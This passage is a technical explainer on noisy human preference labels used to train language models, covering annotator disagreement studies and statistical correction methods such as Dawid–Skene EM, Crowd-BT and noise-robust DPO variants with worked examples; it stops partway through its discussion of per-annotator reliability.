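# Correcting noisy preference labels with posterior estimates, and auditing the corrections

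## What is a noisy preference label, and what does correcting one mean?

Developers of large language models collect human judgements by showing an annotator two responses to the same prompt and recording which one the annotator thinks is better. They then train the model to favour responses like the preferred ones. Many of these preference labels are unreliable. An annotator may misread a response, have no real preference but be required to choose, or have a preference that another annotator would not share. Preference-label correction uses statistical methods to estimate how likely each label is to be right, then changes the label or its influence on training instead of discarding the pair. These changes can be wrong, so the methods need an audit in which a sample of pairs is judged again, independently of the correction.

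A *preference comparison*, or pair, consists of a prompt and two responses, and its *preference label* records which response was preferred. The *true preference* is the preference the label was meant to record. Nobody observes it directly, studies define it differently, and some researchers doubt that every pair has one. A *flip* is a label that contradicts the true preference. A *reversal* switches a label to the other response in order to correct it, and reversing a correct label creates a flip.

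### How comparisons train a model

Annotators usually answer on a scale. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, used in Anthropic's early work, that has no midpoint and so rules out ties. Even with the longer scale, developers commonly reduce the answer to a single bit before training. The chosen response only has to be better than the other, and both can be wrong. Additional labels cost money, and OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) usually collected one label per comparison to cover more comparisons.

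In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the comparisons first train a *reward model*, a network that gives any response a numerical score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all pairs. A second stage uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point.

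Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. For one pair the loss is:

−log σ( β [ log( π_θ(y_w given x) / π_ref(y_w given x) ) − log( π_θ(y_l given x) / π_ref(y_l given x) ) ] )

The prompt is x, the response marked as better is y_w, and the other is y_l. π_θ is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response. π_ref is the probability under a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the same model from before this stage. β is a positive constant that sets the scale. The expression inside σ is the *margin* m, which measures how strongly the model has come to favour y_w over y_l. With a reward model, the margin is the difference between its scores for the two responses.

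Flips do damage because this loss is steepest for pairs whose labels the model contradicts. The size of its slope with respect to the margin is σ(−m), which is about 5% of the maximum at a margin of 3 and about 95% at a margin of −3. Once the model has learned something from the rest of the data, it contradicts many of the flipped labels, so those pairs have a large effect on training.

### Why a label can mislead

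Two pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness, show the difference between a mistake and a near-tie. In the first pair, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test, and the label prefers "That's a tough one." to a full paragraph of sensible advice. In the second, a user wants help with a running routine, and both responses only ask what kind the user has in mind. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the dataset and averaged their margins. The average margin was −5.86 for the first pair and 0.0027 for the second.

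The study-advice label is almost certainly a slip or a misunderstanding. Not all labeling errors are random, though, and many annotators can err in the same direction. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that varying how assertive a response sounded skewed the rate at which people perceived factual errors in it.

The pair in our running example is a *tie*, a comparison in which any true preference is too weak to learn from. Ties are common when annotators are allowed to choose them. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students re-annotate 720 pairs from the Anthropic data with "no preference" as an option, and the students chose it in 20% of their answers. The students also rated each response on its own, and the pairs they disagreed on were mostly different in the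 two formats, so ambiguity depends partly on how the question is asked.

A third kind of label records a real preference that other people do not share. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets with several annotators per pair. Excluding pairs with only ties or slight preferences, annotators disagreed about the winner on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and assigned one or more causes to each. Length contributed to 38% and 44% of cases in the two datasets respectively, an underspecified prompt to 20% and 22%, and hallucinations or other faults in the responses, which some annotators may miss, to 14% and 24%. In one pair, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the responses are 356 and 53 words long. Neither choice is a mistake, so reversing the label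 would only replace one person's taste with another's. The percentages are rough because the researchers agreed only moderately about the causes, but taste and interpretation clearly outweighed faults in the responses.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) makes the same distinction, using "noise" for disagreement that comes from mistakes or unclear guidelines and "signal" for disagreement that comes from beliefs and experience. A single label is seldom enough to tell the two apart. Even one person's answers can conflict. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the typical annotator in two preference datasets routinely gave scores at least 15 points apart on similar prompts.

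### How often annotators disagree, and how often they are wrong

Two people judging the same pair agree roughly 60% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports 72.6% agreement among the annotators who produced the training data and 77.3% among a separate group. Wang and colleagues cite about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. Agreement also depends on the kind of question. Annotators for *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, agreed on 70% of helpfulness comparisons and 86% of harmlessness comparisons. In OpenAI's summarisation project, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, no better than the hired annotators, but about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. This suggests that discussion can settle much disagreement,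 though it may do so by building consensus as well as by exposing mistakes.

Papers on noisy labels often state that 20–40% of preference pairs are wrong. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), for example, states that a share in this range "may be corrupted or inconsistent". Its source is *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), which compiled "noise rates" from earlier work. Most of these rates are for AI judges and reward models. The only one for human annotators is 19–37%, which the paper credits to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023).

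Zheng and colleagues measured agreement between people, not an error rate. They asked 58 people to compare chatbot answers on MT-bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and counted how often two people gave the same verdict. On the first turn, they agreed 81% of the time when both picked a winner and 63% when ties counted as a third verdict. Subtracting these from 100 gives 19 and 37, evidently the source of the range. The 37% figure counts a pair as noisy even if one person calls it a tie and the other slightly prefers one answer. Gao and colleagues also describe the annotators as crowd workers, but most were graduate students whom Zheng and colleagues classed as experts. The entry for AI judges on the same benchmark, 15–34%, similarly matches how often GPT-4 disagreed with those people, first without ties and then with them.

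The rate at which annotators disagree differs from the rate at which they err. Suppose every pair has one true direction and two annotators each err independently with probability e. They disagree when exactly one of them errs, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e). A disagreement rate of 19% then implies an error rate of about 11%, and the 28% among OpenAI's summarisation annotators implies about 17%. The true error rate is higher if annotators share a misconception, and some of the disagreement involves no error if they differ in taste.

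Other estimates come from models. Wang and colleagues found an average margin below zero on about 25% of HH-RLHF training pairs. To interpret these margins, they had GPT-4 relabel a validation set. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest margins, 54.4% of pairs with margins near zero, and 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest margins. A strongly negative margin is therefore fair evidence that the label is flipped, at least by GPT-4's standard, but the 25% also includes pairs that are close to ties.

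*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson et al., 2026) used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to check labels in HH-RLHF, showing it each pair beside a similar pair that seemed to conflict with it. Gemini marked the label as wrong in 14.9% of randomly drawn training pairs and 18.4% of randomly drawn test pairs. Two models from other companies also checked the test split, and any two of the three models agreed on only 60–68% of verdicts, mainly because some marked labels as wrong more readily than others. An error rate in the mid-teens of percent is plausible for this dataset, but a different model could give a substantially different estimate.

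### What can be done with a disputed comparison

A comparison is *disputed* when annotators disagree on it or when a fitted model contradicts its label. The study-advice pair is disputed for the second reason. The table lists the possible treatments, where m is the margin in favour of the recorded winner, "That's a tough one."

| Treatment | What training then aims for | Loss for this pair |
|---|---|---|
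| Keep | Prefer "That's a tough one." | −log σ(m) |
| Delete | Nothing; the pair is gone | none |
| Down-weight | The same preference, with less force | −w log σ(m), with w between 0 and 1 |
| Soften | A limited preference, for example 70% to 30% | −0.7 log σ(m) − 0.3 log σ(−m) |
| Neutralise | No preference either way | −0.5 log σ(m) − 0.5 log σ(−m) |
| Reverse | Prefer the paragraph of advice | −log σ(−m) |

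When a label is down-weighted, the loss still falls as the margin m grows in the recorded direction, only more slowly. A *soft label*, which states the preference as a probability, changes the target. At 70%, the loss is lowest when m is about 0.85, and training pulls larger margins back toward that value. Deleting a pair removes its influence on training, while neutralising it pushes the margin toward zero. Neutralising therefore suits the running routine better than the study advice.

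Some methods combine these treatments. Wang and colleagues reverse labels they believe are wrong and soften ambiguous ones. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) blends keeping, reversing and neutralising each pair's label, in proportions that depend on the pair's margin.

The choice is usually based on a *posterior*, the probability that a label is correct given all the available evidence. The calculation starts with the annotator's *reliability*, which is how often their labels match the true preference, and adjusts it for what other annotators chose or what a fitted model favours. If an annotator is right 80% of the time and a model gives the recorded preference a 10% probability, the posterior is about 31%, so the label is more likely wrong than right. The accuracy of the posterior depends on the assumptions about how errors arise. Cho and colleagues call their own weights "posterior-like"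 and caution against reading them as calibrated probabilities.

### Three things called ground truth

Any test of a correction needs something to count as the right answer, and researchers use "ground truth" for at least three different standards.

The simplest is a *planted flip*, where experimenters reverse some labels on purpose, record which ones, and see whether the method finds them. They don't know whether those labels were right beforehand unless they generated the labels themselves. Gao and colleagues generated theirs by having a trained reward model choose the better response, then added errors at a chosen rate. In their experiments, a label counts as correct if it matches that model's preference.

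*Adjudication* is a final expert ruling on an audited pair under a stated protocol, and the ruling depends partly on that protocol. The InstructGPT team told annotators to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A helpful answer to a dangerous question could therefore be correctly preferred under the first instruction and correctly rejected under the second. The selection of pairs also matters. The "golden set" in *RMB* contains only pairs on which three annotators were unanimous, so it leaves out the disputed comparisons that correction is meant for.

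Some pairs have an *externally checkable answer*. For example, a mathematical solution can be checked for correctness, and a poem can be checked against a prompt that requires every sentence to start with the letter g (Lambert's example). These checks do not depend on anyone's taste, but they cover a narrow range of requests and cannot rank two responses that both pass.

The term also appears where none of these standards applies. *RLTHF* (2025), a paper on directing human annotation to the hardest pairs, reversed every label that its model contradicted (25% of labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in a summarisation dataset) and used the result as ground truth in all its experiments. Models trained on the reversed labels did better than models trained on the originals, which suggests that more of the reversals were right than wrong but does not establish that any particular one was right. A correction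 method evaluated against those labels would score higher for repeating the model's mistakes.

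## How can a correct label be inferred from annotators who disagree?

The simplest way to settle a disagreement is a majority vote, which gives every annotator the same weight. A reliable annotator's vote should count for more, but nobody can score the annotators without knowing the correct labels. Statistical methods therefore estimate the annotators' reliability and the correct labels together. Annotators who are usually right tend to agree with one another, so agreement over many pairs is evidence of who is reliable. The reliability estimates then help to settle each disputed pair.

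### The Dawid–Skene model

The standard method comes from work on medical records. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rate when the patients' true responses are unknown.

For preference data, the model assumes that each pair has a hidden true label, A or B. This label is the answer that best explains the annotators' choices, and no outside standard defines it. Each annotator has a *confusion matrix*, a table of how likely they are to record each label for each true label. With two labels, the matrix reduces to two accuracies, one for pairs where A is better and one for pairs where B is better. An annotator who tends to pick the first response will have high accuracy on pairs where that response is better and low accuracy on the rest. The model also assumes that annotators err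 independently given the true label. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) says this simplification has still proved very useful.

Suppose three annotators are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, whichever response is better, and that A and B are equally likely to be better before they vote. The first annotator chooses A and the other two choose B. If A is better, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The odds for A are therefore 0.144 / 0.036 = 4, so the posterior probability that A is better is 0.8, even though the majority chose B.

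*Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) shows that the logarithm of these odds is a weighted sum of the votes. When an annotator is equally accurate whether the correct label is A or B, the weight is log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)), which is 2.20 at 90% accuracy and 0.41 at 60%. Six annotators with 60% accuracy would therefore have to choose B to outvote one with 90% accuracy who chose A.

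In practice nobody knows the accuracies. Dawid and Skene find them with *expectation–maximisation* (EM), which alternates between two steps. The E-step uses the current accuracies to calculate a posterior for each pair:

q_i(t) = π_t ∏_j C_j(t, y_ij) / Σ_s π_s ∏_j C_j(s, y_ij)

Here q_i(t) is the probability that t is the true label of pair i, and y_ij is the label that annotator j gave it. C_j(t, k) is the entry in annotator j's confusion matrix for recording k when the truth is t, and π_t is the share of all pairs with true label t. The products run over the annotators who judged the pair, and the sum runs over the possible true labels s. The M-step then uses these posteriors to update the accuracies and the shares:

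C_j(t, k) = Σ_{i : y_ij = k} q_i(t) / Σ_i q_i(t)

π_t = (1/N) Σ_i q_i(t)

The sums for C_j cover the pairs that annotator j judged, and N is the total number of pairs. If A has a posterior of 0.8, the pair counts as 0.8 of a correct answer for each annotator who chose A and 0.2 for each who chose B. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. Raykar and colleagues start the loop from the majority vote.

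The EM loop can estimate annotators' accuracies without being given them. In a hypothetical example, the same three annotators judge 100 pairs. They all agree on 34, the first disagrees with the other two on 18, and the second and third are each outvoted on 24. These are the counts expected if their accuracies are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. The first annotator agrees with each of the others on 58 pairs, while the second and third agree with each other on only 52. If their errors are independent, the first must be the most accurate. The table shows EM starting from the majority vote, assuming for simplicity that each annotator is equally accurate in both directions.

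| Round | Accuracy of the first | Accuracy of the other two | Probability that the first is right when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Final | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The posterior favors the majority label until the sixth round of EM, and the accuracy estimates take many more rounds to settle. Dawid and Skene call EM "slow but sure".

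A second solution, with accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 and every true label reversed, fits these 100 pairs equally well, so the labels alone cannot rule it out. Starting EM from the majority vote leads to the first solution, which is the right choice only if the annotators are mostly better than chance. In larger problems EM can also stop at a local optimum, so Raykar and colleagues suggest running it from several starting points.

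Annotators who have labeled few pairs cause a different problem. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) points out that EM often estimates error probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, as it did in Dawid and Skene's original paper. An annotator with an estimated accuracy of 1 can never be outvoted. Pullin and colleagues add a prior that acts roughly like eight extra ratings at 60% accuracy. With two possible labels, an annotator who was right on all three pairs with the same true label would then get an estimated accuracy of about 0.71 on such pairs instead of 1.

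Weighting annotators is most useful when they make different kinds of errors. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the Dawid–Skene model over majority voting for such annotators. If all annotators share one accuracy, which is the same for both labels, and the prior is even, the two methods choose the same label.

### Ties and training weights

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong et al., 2026) applies the Dawid–Skene model to preference data. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), allows the labels A, B and tie. Each annotator therefore has a three-by-three confusion matrix, which can capture habits such as marking a tie to avoid choosing. The EM updates are the same as above. The paper describes the hidden preference as a statistical summary of conflicting judgements and does not claim that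 every pair has one objectively correct answer.

After EM finishes, RGPO takes the most probable label as the correction. If that label is a tie, RGPO removes the pair, because DPO needs a winner and a loser. MultiPref, one of its two datasets, has 10,461 pairs with about four labels each from a pool of 227 annotators. An equal-weight vote labeled 12% of these pairs as ties, while RGPO labeled 29% as ties and removed them. In HelpSteer2, the other dataset, the share of ties rose from 12% with the equal-weight vote to 32% with RGPO.

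Some of these ties may be pairs on which every annotator had a preference. If annotators split between A and B on many pairs, the model can fit the splits by treating those pairs as ties on which people chose at random. A real difference in taste, such as when some people prefer gold and others silver, produces the same split. Removing such a pair avoids imposing one group's taste on the other, but the inferred label "tie" wrongly implies that the annotators were indifferent.

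RGPO also gives each remaining pair a training weight. It first scores each annotator's reliability as the average of the three correct-answer probabilities in their confusion matrix. It then sets aside the tie votes and calculates p, the share of the remaining reliability that belongs to annotators who chose A. The weight depends on how lopsided this share is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

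weight = ½ [1 + tanh(1 − H)]

H, the entropy of the split, is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the two sides are equal. The weight multiplies the pair's DPO loss. With four equally reliable annotators and the default settings, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, a three-to-one split gets 0.59, and an even split gets 0.50, so an evenly split pair keeps more than half the influence of a unanimous one.

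The weight also reduces the influence of the corrections that matter most. In the earlier example, one annotator with a reliability of 0.9 outvoted two with 0.6, and A had a posterior of 0.8. The first annotator has only 43% of the total reliability, so H is close to 1 and the weight is 0.51. RGPO would change the majority's label to A and then give the pair almost the lowest possible weight. Using the posterior as the weight would avoid this, since it measures how well the votes support the chosen label.

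In one of the paper's examples, two annotators preferred response A to a question about keeping food warm, two preferred response B, and RGPO chose A. This choice may have been due to the annotators' estimated reliabilities or to the prior. A wins about twice as often as B in the equal-weight labels for MultiPref, and the model learns such base rates from the data. If all four annotators were equally reliable, a prior like that would settle every even split in favor of A unless the model inferred a tie.

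The reliability estimates are also uneven in quality. On MultiPref they average 0.646, and most lie between 0.5 and 0.8. Huang and colleagues attribute the lowest scores, those under 0.4, mainly to annotators who judged very few pairs. HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, so the researchers treated each position in the list of annotations as one annotator. The six positions received reliabilities from 0.479 to 0.699 and showed distinct scoring patterns. This suggests that the positions differ systematically, but the cause could be the order in which the dataset lists its annotations. If different people fill the same position on different pairs, that position's confusion matrix describes a mixture of those people.

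Huang and colleagues evaluated RGPO by training models on its labels, and these models mostly outperformed their baselines. This is indirect evidence about the labels, because the gains could come from the corrections, the removals or the weights.

### Linking pairs through scores

The Dawid–Skene model uses one comparison to help label another only by estimating how reliable the annotators are. If the same items appear in several comparisons, the other results for those items can also be used as evidence. When A usually beats C and C usually beats B, a vote for B over A looks doubtful whoever cast it.

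Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced, uses both links. It gives each item a score s, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and gives each annotator k a reliability η_k:

P(k prefers A to B) = η_k σ(s_A − s_B) + (1 − η_k) σ(s_B − s_A)

In this model, the true preference is partly random. It favours A with probability σ(s_A − s_B), so two items with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. The probability that an annotator chooses A is the sum of the probabilities of two cases. Either A is truly preferred and the annotator reports it correctly, or B is truly preferred and the annotator gets it wrong. Fitting alternates between updating the scores and the reliabilities to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with a small penalty that keeps the scores finite.

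If an annotator guesses, η is 0.5 and the formula gives 50% whatever the scores are, so their labels don't affect the ranking. If an annotator always reports the opposite of the truth, η is 0 and the model in effect reverses their labels. Bayes' rule also gives the posterior probability that a single label is correct, which is ηp / [ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p)], where p is the probability that the scores assign to the recorded winner. The 31% posterior in the previous section comes from this formula, with η = 0.8 and p = 0.1.

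Chen and colleagues tested Crowd-BT on 4,000 simulated labels from 100 annotators, measuring the share of item pairs that the fitted scores ordered correctly. When the annotators' average reliability was 67%, the share was 80.0% for plain Bradley–Terry and 86.9% for Crowd-BT. When it was 50%, the shares were 54.2% and 84.9%. Crowd-BT still did well at 50% because the pool contained both good and bad annotators, and the method could distinguish between them.

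At an average of 33%, starting from the usual assumption that every annotator is perfect gave an accuracy of 10.9%, nearly a complete reversal of the true ranking. This is the mirror-image solution from the Dawid–Skene example. Starting instead from each annotator's results on five pairs with known answers raised accuracy to 89.7%. A handful of trusted answers can therefore show which way round the labels go, even if they are too few to measure any annotator's reliability well.

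In a related simulation with an average reliability of 67%, the estimated reliabilities correlated with the true ones at 0.945 to 0.972. The benefit was smaller on real data. Chen and colleagues had 624 people compare the reading difficulty of passages from documents with known grade levels. Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of document pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for plain Bradley–Terry and 66.9% when a majority vote settled each pair first. It also estimated that about half the annotators were perfectly reliable, although they had made only about 20 comparisons each on average. Some of those estimates probably reflect the shortage of data that Pullin and colleagues warn about.

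### Estimating rewards and competence together

Crowd-BT assumes that an unreliable annotator misreports easy preferences as often as hard ones. If η is 0.8, the annotator will choose the worse item about 20% of the time even when the difference is enormous. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, use a model in which large differences are easier to see:

P(s prefers A to B) = σ(β_s (r_A − r_B))

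Here r is an item's reward, which plays the same role as the score in Crowd-BT, and β_s is the competence of annotator s. A competence of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, 0 means random guessing, and −1 means the annotator systematically prefers the worse item. An annotator with a competence of 0.5 chooses the better item 62% of the time when the rewards differ by 1 and 88% when they differ by 4. GLAD, an extension of Dawid–Skene described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, similarly multiplies an annotator's ability by how easy the item is.

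Shejole and colleagues fit the model with an algorithm called BoRaEM. Its hidden quantities are mathematical aids, one for each comparison, that turn a difficult optimisation into a series of simple ones. They are not true labels. For comparison i, let d_i be the reward of the chosen item minus the reward of the rejected one, and let z_i = β_s d_i. The E-step calculates κ_i = tanh(z_i/2) / (2z_i), or ¼ when z_i is zero. The M-step then updates each annotator's competence:

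β_s = Σ d_i / (2 Σ κ_i d_i²)

The sums cover the comparisons that annotator s made. The numerator is positive if the annotator usually chooses the item with the higher reward, close to zero if they choose at random, and negative if they consistently choose the item with the lower reward. With the competences held fixed, the algorithm solves a set of linear equations for the rewards. It alternates between updating the competences and the rewards until both converge. The fitted rewards show which labels favour the item with the lower reward, although BoRaEM does not directly produce a posterior for each label.

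Only the product of competence and reward affects the predictions, so doubling every reward and halving every competence leaves them unchanged. The algorithm therefore fixes the scale of the rewards. Reversing the signs of both also leaves the predictions unchanged, which is the mirror-image problem again, so BoRaEM starts every annotator at a competence of 0.8.

Shejole and colleagues prove that the fit improves at every round and converges to a stationary point, where small changes bring no further improvement. Under certain conditions, each M-step also ends near the best solution for that step. Neither result guarantees that the algorithm finds the true rewards. The second result requires, among other conditions, that the number of comparisons grow in proportion to the number of annotators times the number of items. The larger of the two real datasets has 250,249 comparisons, and that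 product is about 37 million.

For that dataset, 4,091 people judged which of two faces looked older, so the inferred orderings can be checked against the real ages. BoRaEM put 79.21% of pairs in the right order, compared with 79.17% for Crowd-BT and 79.01% for plain Bradley–Terry. An earlier method that fits the same model by gradient descent reached 79.20% but took 83 seconds instead of 7. On the reading-difficulty data, Crowd-BT did best at 70.02%, followed by BoRaEM at 69.59% and Bradley–Terry at 68.04%. Accounting for competence made almost no difference on the face data, perhaps because the dataset's creators had already removed annotators who failed test questions.

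The benefit is much clearer when many annotators are bad. Shejole and colleagues added artificial annotators to the face data, including ones that guessed, always favoured one side of the screen, or reversed their answers. As the artificial annotators' share of the pool grew to 44%, BoRaEM and two similar methods held up best, while plain Bradley–Terry deteriorated sharply.

Estimating competence can also make the results worse, because every annotator adds a quantity to estimate. In simulations with no adversarial annotators and few comparisons per person, plain Bradley–Terry recovered the order of the rewards better than BoRaEM or Crowd-BT. It remains unclear how well BoRaEM recovers competence itself, because the simulations started from known competences but Shejole and colleagues scored only the order of the rewards.

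## How can a label be corrected when each comparison was judged only once?

The Dawid–Skene model works only if annotators label some of the same pairs. When every pair has a single label, annotators can't be compared with each other, so a careless annotator's labels look no different from a careful one's. The check on each label then has to come from a model fitted to the rest of the data. Only one person may have judged the study-advice pair, but in many other pairs annotators preferred the response that answered the question. A model trained on those labels will tend to score the paragraph of advice above "That's a tough one.", which contradicts the recorded label.

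Crowd-BT also draws on other comparisons, but it needs the same items to appear repeatedly. Responses to different prompts almost never repeat, so the pairs are linked only because the network tends to give similar texts similar scores. The network's estimate is less independent of the disputed label than another person's judgment would be, because the pair is normally part of the training data. A large network can eventually memorise the label, and its scores then no longer contradict it.

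In the formulas below, m is the margin in favour of the recorded winner, and p = σ(m) is the probability the model gives to the recorded direction. The methods differ mainly in whether the chance of a flip is the same for every label, depends on the annotator, or depends on the pair.

### One flip rate for every label

The simplest assumption is that every label has the same probability ε of being flipped, regardless of the pair or the judge. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) define the true preference as a draw from a Bradley–Terry model with hidden rewards. Noise then flips that preference with probability ε, which must be below one half.

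Flips of this kind weaken preferences but do not reverse them. Suppose the true preference favours A 90% of the time and ε is 20%. A then wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of recorded comparisons. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) derive the resulting shift in DPO's target margin in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*. In this example, the margin falls from log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. With unlimited data, the model would learn too small a margin but would still prefer the right response. Real datasets are finite and often contain each pair only once, so the model can learn individual flips instead of averaging them out.

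*Conservative DPO*, which Eric Mitchell proposed in a 2023 note, softens every label by the flip rate:

L_conservative = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

At ε = 0.2, the target for every pair is 80%, or a margin of 1.39. This limits how far any one flipped label can move the model, but it does not correct for the noise. If A is certain to be better, ordinary training on the noisy labels settles at 80% for A. Conservative DPO settles at 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, which is further from the correct 100%.

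*Robust DPO*, the method that Chowdhury and colleagues propose, subtracts the second term instead of adding it and then rescales the result:

L_robust = [ −(1 − ε) log σ(m) + ε log σ(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε)

To see why this removes the bias, let t be the margin in the true direction and write ℓ(t) = −log σ(t) for the ordinary DPO loss on a correct label. With probability 1 − ε the label is correct, and the robust loss is [(1 − ε)ℓ(t) − εℓ(−t)] / (1 − 2ε). With probability ε the label is a flip, and the loss is [(1 − ε)ℓ(−t) − εℓ(t)] / (1 − 2ε). In the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, the ℓ(−t) terms cancel:

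[(1 − ε)² − ε²] ℓ(t) / (1 − 2ε) = ℓ(t)

On average, then, the robust loss on noisy labels equals the ordinary loss on correct ones, but it is not necessarily right for any particular label. Suppose ten pairs are nearly identical, eight labeled correctly and two flipped, and the model assigns probability q to the true direction. At ε = 0.2, each correct label pushes the margin toward the truth with a force of (1 − q) + 1/3, and each flipped label pushes it away with a force of q + 1/3. The net force is 10(1 − q), the same as ten correct labels would produce under ordinary DPO.

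The two flips in this example push harder in the wrong direction than they would under ordinary DPO, as Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge. The method relies on the correct labels also pushing harder and outnumbering the flips. A flip with no similar pairs to outweigh it does more damage than under ordinary DPO, and because its force never falls below 1/3, the loss keeps pushing the margin the wrong way.

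Robust DPO also needs more data, by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² in the paper's theoretical bound. That is 2.8 times as much at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times at 40%. The theory treats the flip rate ε as known, but in practice developers have to tune it. On HH-RLHF, Chowdhury and colleagues tried rates from 10% to 40% and got the best results at 10%, judging by how often the model agreed with held-out labels. Those labels contain flips too, so the result doesn't show that 10% of the labels are wrong.

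A newer loss behaves very differently on pairs that the model contradicts. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, introduce Unbiased DPO (UDPO), whose loss equals the following expression up to a constant:

L = −log [ (1 − ε)p + εp̄ ], where p̄ = 1 − p

The expression in brackets is the probability of the recorded label, allowing for the chance that it was flipped. Chowdhury and colleagues considered this loss and rejected it because its average differs from the ordinary DPO loss. Despite that difference, the loss has its minimum at the true preference probability, given enough data and the right ε.

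The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the margin toward the recorded winner when ε is 20%. A negative number means the loss pushes it away from that winner.

| Model's probability for the recorded direction | Ordinary DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | UDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.79 | 1.32 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.23 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
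| 90% | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.43 | 0.07 |

A label that the model strongly contradicts has almost no influence under UDPO, but it has more influence than any other label under the other three losses.

Wang, Liu and colleagues also prove that setting UDPO's flip rate too high is safe, which is useful when nobody knows the real rate. However, they assume that every true preference is certain. When a true preference is uncertain, overestimating the flip rate can make the model too confident. Suppose the true preference favours A only 70% of the time and 10% of labels are flips, so that A wins 66% of recorded comparisons. With ε set correctly to 10%, UDPO recovers the 70%. With ε set to 40%, the bracketed expression cannot exceed 60%, so the model gets as close as it can to 66% by becoming certain of A.

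All these methods apply one flip rate to the whole dataset. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) objects that methods built on a global flip rate "cannot tell which comparisons are wrong". This is true of conservative and robust DPO, which don't estimate whether an individual label is wrong. But the two bracketed terms in the UDPO loss correspond to a correct label and a flip, so their relative size shows which is more likely. RE-PO calculates this explicitly and also accounts for who gave the label.

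### A reliability for each annotator

RE-PO replaces the shared flip rate with a reliability η for each annotator. Cao and colleagues define the true preference as the label that would have been recorded without annotation errors. Each label has a hidden variable z, which is 1 if the label matches the true preference and 0 if it is a flip. An annotator's reliability is the probability that z is 1.

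RE-PO assumes that labels arise as in Crowd-BT, with the language model's margin in place of the difference between two item scores. The posterior probability that a label is correct therefore has the same form:

w = pη / [ pη + (1 − p)(1 − η) ]

When p is 0.1 and the annotator's reliability η is 0.8, w is 0.31, as in the earlier example, so the label is probably wrong. For a second annotator with a reliability of 0.95, w = 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045) = 0.68, so the label is probably right. In general, a label is more likely wrong than right when p is below 1 − η, which is 20% for the first annotator and 5% for the second.

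The formula is easier to interpret in terms of log-odds:

log( w / (1 − w) ) = m + log( η / (1 − η) )

The second term is the weight of an equally accurate annotator's vote in the Dawid–Skene model. The fitted model's margin acts as the weight of one more vote. In the example, the margin is −2.20, while the annotators' votes have weights of 1.39 and 2.94.

The result therefore depends on the margins having the right scale. If an overconfident model doubled every margin, the posterior for the more reliable annotator's label would fall from 0.68 to 0.19, even though the model would still rank every pair the same way.

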